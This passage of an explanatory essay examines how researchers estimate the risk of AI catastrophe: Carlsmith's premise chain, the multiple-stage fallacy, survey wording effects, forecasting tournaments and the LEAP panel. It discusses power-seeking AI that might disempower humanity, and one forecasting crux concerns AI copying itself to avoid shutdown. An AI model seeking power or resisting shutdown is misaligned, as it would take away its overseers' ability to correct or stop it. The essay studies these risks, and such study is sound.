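Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every premise, with the sixth capped at 100%, raises the product to 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. The first total is about eight times the second, yet few people could explain why 40% is a better estimate than 50% for the third premise. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

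The same change in probability affects the product most when it applies to the least likely premises. Raising a premise from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. Someone with time to research one or two premises should therefore start with the third and fifth.

A chain also makes it easier to see where people disagree. In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed the same six premises. They were more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would exist, and gave higher figures for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%). But they were also much more confident that people would stop those systems, and gave only 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three.

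The group estimated a 1% chance that all six premises would come true, but multiplying its six separate estimates gives 0.2%. Rounding could explain some of that gap. A gap can also arise because the typical answer to each question may come from a different person, so the product of those answers may not match anyone's view.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In the multiple-stage fallacy, a long chain of stages makes an outcome look too unlikely. Yudkowsky attributes the fallacy to several mistakes. One of his examples is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's presidential campaign might fail. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original opinion of Trump, when he should have imagined how that opinion would change after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's account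 and defends the method of multiplying the probabilities of the stages.

Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of four steps towards catastrophe is 90% likely, and if it isn't, each is 10% likely. Before any step has happened, each looks 50% likely, and a forecaster who multiplies those figures gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The correct probability that all four happen is ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴, or about 33%.

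The forecaster failed to update on the earlier steps. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step becomes 82% likely. If the second also happens, the third is 89% likely, and if all three happen, the fourth is 90% likely. Multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and 90% gives the correct answer of 33%. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know to assume the earlier steps happened when estimating each new one update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one would.

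People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a chain has twelve steps that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 89%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will put that chance at 28%. Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants to reject a conclusion has a reason to keep listing steps.

Finally, a catastrophe may happen even if one of the steps does not. Carlsmith gives the example of people building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound on the probability of catastrophes in which AI seeks power. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse an AI that obeys them.

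Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that each of his figures assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded a related fault in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of stopping the process.

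He also points out that businesses often predict sales this way, by estimating how many website visitors will reach each stage of a purchase. Those estimates work fairly well, but a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers. Nobody has such records for AI takeovers, so the comparison supports the method of multiplying probabilities more than the estimates people use in it.

Carlsmith tried to reduce the problem by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave 65% to the systems becoming possible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the systems then causing a catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. He deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. He also warned that a short argument can make it hard to see how many things have to happen, and a forecaster who gives a single number for the catastrophe may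 overlook all of them.

The same bias can inflate the risk estimate when the chain leads to a good outcome. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that catastrophe might be the default and that several things would have to go right to prevent it. If safety requires six achievements, each 80% likely given the others, the chance of achieving all six is about 26% and the risk is about 74%. Someone who underestimates the probability of each achievement will exaggerate the risk, just as someone who underestimates the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises will understate it. Forecasters who try both versions should check whether each step is necessary, because a single good safety method might make several of the six unnecessary.

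### Multiplying guesses

Another objection is that all the numbers in the chain are guesses, so multiplying them only produces a more elaborate guess. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He asks readers to hold his figures "very lightly" and says his premises are too vague for a prediction market, where people bet on questions with clear answers. He gave numbers because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would communicate even less and make disagreements harder to discuss.

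*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the complaint by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. People who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities from experts, and refusing to estimate doesn't let them avoid a decision, since doing nothing is also a decision. The paper adds that this argument doesn't require anyone to take every absurd story about a vast disaster seriously, because the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

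This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. The error in the product of six guesses depends on whether the individual errors cancel. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all six are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 11.

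Carlsmith suspected that some of his errors affected several of his estimates at once. Most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it, which might have pushed all his figures up. But he also felt that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out to be wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed. He tried to allow for both but found it difficult.

### Are we probably in a low-risk world?

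Most people who estimate a probability for each step are unsure of their estimates. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist, argued that accounting for this parameter uncertainty makes AI look much safer. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed someone would invent AGI. When asked directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI would then cause a catastrophe, they gave an average of 23%.

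Bates next ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. Over 5,000 runs, just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Low answers affect the result of this simulation much more than high ones. If four draws are 60% and one is 10%, their product is about 1.3%. Even a sixth draw of 100% leaves it there, because multiplying by a probability can't raise the product. A single sceptical answer is therefore enough to put a simulated world in the low-risk group.

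The trouble is the step from these results to a headline figure of 1.6%. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is easy to control and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. In the other, it is hard to control and the risk is 30%. The two averages are

- arithmetic mean: (0.1% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 15%
- geometric mean: √(0.001 × 0.3) = 1.7%

(Bates averaged odds instead of probabilities, which would give 2.0%.)

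The arithmetic mean is the right probability to use for betting. Among 2,000 planets in this position, half of each kind, about 1 of the safer planets and 300 of the more dangerous ones would suffer a catastrophe, which is 301 in 2,000, or 15%. An outsider who sold bets paying $100 for each catastrophe would need to charge $15 to break even. Charging $1.70, based on the geometric mean, would lose more than $13 per bet on average. The geometric mean can also give absurd results. If there is a 99% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible, the geometric mean of the risk is zero.

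The arithmetic mean is the right average here because Bates's claim was about how likely we are to live in different worlds. For the simulation it was 9.7%, about six times the headline figure. Bates defended the geometric mean of odds partly on the grounds that some forecasters prefer it, but they prefer it for combining several people's forecasts of one event.

Multiplying together the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question gives almost the same number as the simulation's 9.7%, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent. The simulation adds information only about the spread.

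Even 9.7% probably understates what the respondents believed. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers, the average falls to 2.6%, because most simulated worlds combine one person's low answers for some steps with the other's high answers for the rest. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.7% to about 17%. Bates acknowledged that mixing respondents' answers is unreliable when answers to different steps are correlated.

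The result also depended on a few extreme answers. When Bates later removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The spread is still useful if it reflects something people could find out. In the earlier example, the risk is 0.1% in one world and 30% in the other, or 15% overall. A precaution that removed the risk but sacrificed 5% of everything at stake would therefore be worth taking. If research could first reveal which world we are in, though, we would need the precaution only in the dangerous one. The average loss would fall from 5% to about 2.5%, so the research would be worth giving up nearly 2.5% of everything at stake.

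Bates thought it would be most useful to learn whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. Self-described experts gave such an AI a 76% chance of disempowering humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents, and this was the main difference between the two groups. However, the low-risk worlds in the simulation came from differences of opinion between 42 people. If half of them say 10% and half say 90%, it doesn't follow that half of all possible worlds have a risk of 10%. Some respondents may be wrong, and others may be unsure about things that no research could settle in advance.

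Bates didn't think a 1.6% risk justified ignoring the problem, and compared it to an operation that has a 1.6% chance of killing a patient who volunteers to save a stranger. Bates advised spending more on finding out how dangerous the world is.

### Changing the order of events

In a companion essay, Bates examined structural uncertainty by changing the model and keeping the step probabilities the same. Carlsmith's chain doesn't represent time, so it doesn't allow for someone discovering a reliable way to control AI after the steps towards catastrophe have begun but before the last one. Bates instead modelled which would come first: catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, a complete solution to the control problem, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. The dates for AI came from the same survey.

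Allowing for the chance that a solution comes first cut the estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Using only the median answers would have missed this effect, because respondents typically expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, which would always be too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, and the dates were uncertain.

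A smaller example shows why comparing medians is misleading. Suppose a catastrophe would happen in 2045, 2055 or 2065 unless a solution arrives first, and the solution will arrive in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Each date is equally likely, and the timing of the catastrophe and the solution is independent. The median catastrophe date is five years before the median solution date, so comparing only the medians implies that the catastrophe is certain. But the solution comes first in three of the nine possible pairs of dates, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to two-thirds.

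The size of the effect depends on Bates's definition of a solution, which eliminates the danger from out-of-control AI in one step. A partial solution that companies adopt slowly would prevent fewer catastrophes. Some of the reduction also came from other disasters happening first, which is not an improvement. Bates considered the new model better suited to questions about dates, but not better in every way, and expected that an expert could find another assumption with twice the effect.

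Changing another assumption might raise the risk instead. Bates's models include only one AGI, but if companies build many, containing the first doesn't guarantee that people will contain the next. If twenty systems each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 33%. Estimating Carlsmith's six premises more precisely would not reveal an omission like this, because the number of systems isn't part of the chain.

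### The chance that the argument is wrong

No model can include every way in which it might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for this while studying whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

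P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed at one in a thousand as well. The second part of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

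Serious mistakes in scientific papers are common enough to matter when estimating risk. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. One collider safety argument needed about 30 steps, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. A collider in the United States had run for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety case. The case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

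"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes mistakes in the background theory, the model and the calculation. A 1954 American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because of a mistake in the model. Its designers understood the physics but had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Applied to AI, the theory might be that capable systems tend to seek power, the model would be the six premises, and the calculation would be multiplying their probabilities. Calculation errors deserve attention even when the arithmetic looks easy, since audits have found errors in most of the everyday spreadsheets examined.

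Allowing for a flawed argument nearly always raises an estimate as low as one in a billion, but it could raise or lower a figure like Carlsmith's 5%. The chance of a flaw is also much higher than one in a thousand, because the argument concerns machines nobody had built and a society nobody had observed. Suppose a reader gives the argument a 60% chance of being sound. If the reader would put the risk at 20% were the argument flawed, the total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. If the reader would put it at only 1%, the total is 3.4%. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% risk, but they see a 20% chance that it is flawed and would put the risk at 10% in that case. Their overall estimate should then be about 81%.

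The reader has to guess these inputs too, and the risk if the argument is wrong is usually the hardest to judge. Ord and colleagues suggest reducing the chance of a flaw by having other people repeat the calculation and by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. AI forecasters have had little of this protection. When Bates searched for models of AI risk that gave a probability for every step, all eleven results were Carlsmith's report or reviews of it that used the same premises. The reviewers could correct his numbers, but if the premises left out an important route to catastrophe, all eleven estimates did too.

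## Asking experts and forecasters

Researchers can also ask many people what they expect and let each reason in their own way, rather than relying on a single shared chain of premises. They have surveyed AI specialists and run tournaments for people with good forecasting records, and some of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### How wording moves the dates

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They did this for the research group AI Impacts, and they described near-total automation in two ways:

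- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both questions, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

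An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are almost seventy years apart. Different respondents answered the two questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap because the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, which would make 2116 a forecast of deployment.

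A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the year in which each would be reached. They asked the other half for the probabilities at three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date gives them equal weight.

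Analysing the answers also involves choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, so an analyst who averages the curves, as Grace and colleagues did, will probably announce an earlier date than one who takes the median.

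AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The dates had moved to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The median chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had doubled in a year from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher answers.

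Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 replied. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected to the previous round's 15% response rate, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but we still don't know what the people who didn't reply believed. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to think so, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

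Estimates of very small risks can depend heavily on whether people are asked for percentages or odds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in …"), their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. That result comes from a discussion of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, in which an institute employee guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal.

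Asking experts about dangers one at a time may also raise the total risk their answers imply. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be above 85%.

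In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own expert panel a single question about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. This result doesn't strictly contradict the first study's, because the risks in that study overlap and only it counts damage to democracy, but a planner who read only one of the two would prepare very differently for the next five years. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also disagreed about what to prepare for. When they chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice, at 26.8%.

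### A tournament about extinction

Surveys collect people's first answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked within their own group, superforecasters or experts, and later joined mixed teams. The institute could not pay them for being right about extinction, so it paid bonuses for arguments that persuaded others and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

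| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, killing at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | About 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the gap between the groups in percentage points was larger for AI than for any other risk. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

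The format may be partly to blame. Discussing the institute's announcement, former participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and reading others' hurried notes, and one had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI wouldn't explain that, so some of the gap between the two groups probably comes from different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

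### What the first scores showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
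| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further off. But over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. Because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, their better scores on AI may come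 partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowledge of the subject.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on those. (Members of the public did far worse than either group.)

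The most important result for forecasts of advanced AI is that people's accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their views on long-run risk. The more accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either 0.38% or 3%, so their track records can't be used to choose between the two estimates.

The test was not very sensitive, since it used only 38 questions and most participants had similar scores. Still, with 169 people, a correlation of more than about 0.15 would normally have been statistically significant, and even that would explain only about 2% of the variation in their views. The institute can repeat the test in 2030 with longer-range questions. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely, and experts 9%.

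The lack of connection isn't surprising. Getting short-run trends right, as in the early chapters of *AI 2027*, may reveal little about how well someone can judge which constraints AI will remove by 2100.

### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, in a project it called an adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned group 31.

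The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. (Because of how the institute chose them, the size of the gap says nothing about opinion in general.)

The institute then asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer to a top crux would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

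A rational person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, and this limits what any crux can do. Suppose someone at 20% would go to 22% if METR made such a finding and to 12% if it didn't. Those numbers fit together only if they already think the finding 80% likely (0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12% = 20%). A sceptic might go from 0.1% to 0.4% after the same finding. The gap would then have grown from 19.9 points to 21.6, although both had moved in the same direction. It would shrink to about 12 points if the finding never came. (These probabilities are invented.)

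The two groups agreed more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But they differed on when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

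Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and how quickly. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed people's arrival on most continents. No result due by 2030 is likely to show which reference class is the right one.

The concerned participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps than the sceptics did. One commenter on the institute's post suggested that this is because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will occur. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade smart people with good track records is a strong sign that it is weak. That would be a good reason for doubt if those track records came from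 questions like this one, but there was no link in the tournament between short-run accuracy and views on risk.

### Forecasts that came due in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more regular exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. At launch, it listed 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts from different fields made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

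LEAP also had a problem with wording. Its launch report said that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the experts had been asked what share of the panel would say that rapid progress best described the world by then. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would say so and still think all of them mistaken. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after criticism from titotal and others, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

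Several of LEAP's forecasts quickly became out of date. Benjamin Todd, a writer who is on the panel, compared these and other forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that he underestimated it too.

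| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
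| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the test had 15 problems. When the panel made its forecast, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The new model solved five. The time-horizon forecast comes from Wave 8 of the panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that already nearly matched what the median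 expert expected by December.

The largest misses were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of about 2050 for AI solving a long-standing problem of this kind. In December 2024 they gave a median of about 2054, even though they now expected machines to do every task five years sooner than before. In September 2026 AI appeared to solve one of the Millennium problems, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

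A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, so forecasts with nearer dates are a fairer test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), from August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance of a solution in 2026, at most a few months before the apparent solution. Todd explains that he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

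Todd gives two other reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. If AI improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% can take about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test where AI scores very low may be only a few doublings from being easy.

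These misses are related, because better models raise coding performance, mathematics performance and revenue together. Five independent forecasts, each with a 5% chance of being this wrong, would all fail about once in three million times, but here the number of independent errors may be closer to one. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts take this view and expect forecasts to do better later. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI.

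The forecasts of GDP and employment were more accurate, including the modest growth that economists expected in the survey described earlier. Their accuracy is weak evidence about later growth, but the pattern fits the earlier distinction between chess and driving. Forecasters may have underestimated the speed of progress mainly where AI could advance without anyone else's cooperation.

Todd judges that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months took six to eighteen. However, these leaders chose what to predict and didn't answer the same questions as the panel. The result also depends on which leaders are counted. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025.

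The panel has since raised its expectations only slightly. In Wave 8 the median expert thought it 80% likely that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning an affordable system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each desk job. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century included, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by around 2057. By November the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The difference between the two milestones is too small to explain the thirty-year gap between the forecasts.

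### Questions that nobody can score in time

Forecasters can't be rewarded in their lifetimes for the accuracy of their forecasts for 2100. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which two groups of skilled forecasters work separately and each group earns more the closer its forecast is to the other's median. If each group expects the other to try hard to find the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. Organizers can pay both groups as soon as they have answered.

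The weakness is that a group scores best by matching what it expects the others to write, even if it thinks they are wrong. A team that believes a risk is 5% but expects the other team to answer 1% should also answer 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk for every cause. They may have had better judgment, or their views may have been close to typical, which would make other people's answers easier to guess.

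Conditional questions offer another way to learn something sooner. In Wave 9 of LEAP, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and rapid progress has a 25% chance. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. In 2030 the forecaster can replace the 4% with 10% or 2%, without waiting for 2100. (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* applies the same approach to benefits, which include a ten-year rise in life expectancy.)

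Neither the 10% nor the 2% estimate has been tested, and one never will be, because only one of the conditions can come true. The difference between them may also have causes other than speed. Rapid progress is more likely in a world where governments leave AI companies alone, and such a world might be more dangerous even if AI progressed at the same pace. An official who slowed AI by some other means therefore could not count on cutting the risk from 10% to 2%.

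Near-term questions can fail more simply, by not covering the event people cared about. Wave 9 asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because both models had already been released.

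### Whether AI can do the forecasting

AI now matches or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten in November 2026. Forecasters had underestimated this progress too. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the main test of AI forecasting, by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033.

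Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that passing the test would mean less than it seems. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but it makes three specific objections. The human score dates from 2024 and comes from different questions. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps a lot. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, which makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If each of twenty entrants had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems also do well in live competitions, which weakens the objections about the human score and luck.

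An AI forecaster costs far less than a team of people and can answer thousands of related questions. That would be most useful for the conditional questions that plans for AI depend on. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters and expected it to improve gradually.

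Questions about cause and effect are harder still, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An AI could in principle forecast all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background conditions and compare the cases that differ only in the policy. The institute is testing this approach with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the true effect, then compare it with the forecast.

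AI models used as forecasters also seem to share people's blind spot about AI. They too gave about a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026. Asking them to assume fast AI progress doesn't help, because they raise all their AI estimates without working out what that assumption implies.

Asking more language models doesn't add much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the AI Impacts question about extinction, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts differ far more. The models' median matches the researchers' median in December 2024, and since models learn from much the same writing, they may largely be repeating what people have published.

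Long-range forecasts by AI have hardly any track record yet. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove everything an AI knows about recent events and then ask it to predict them, so that they could score it without waiting decades. Even an excellent score would be weaker evidence about a period in which AI does nearly all the research, because people did nearly all of it in the decades being predicted.

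## Stating the uncertainty and deciding anyway

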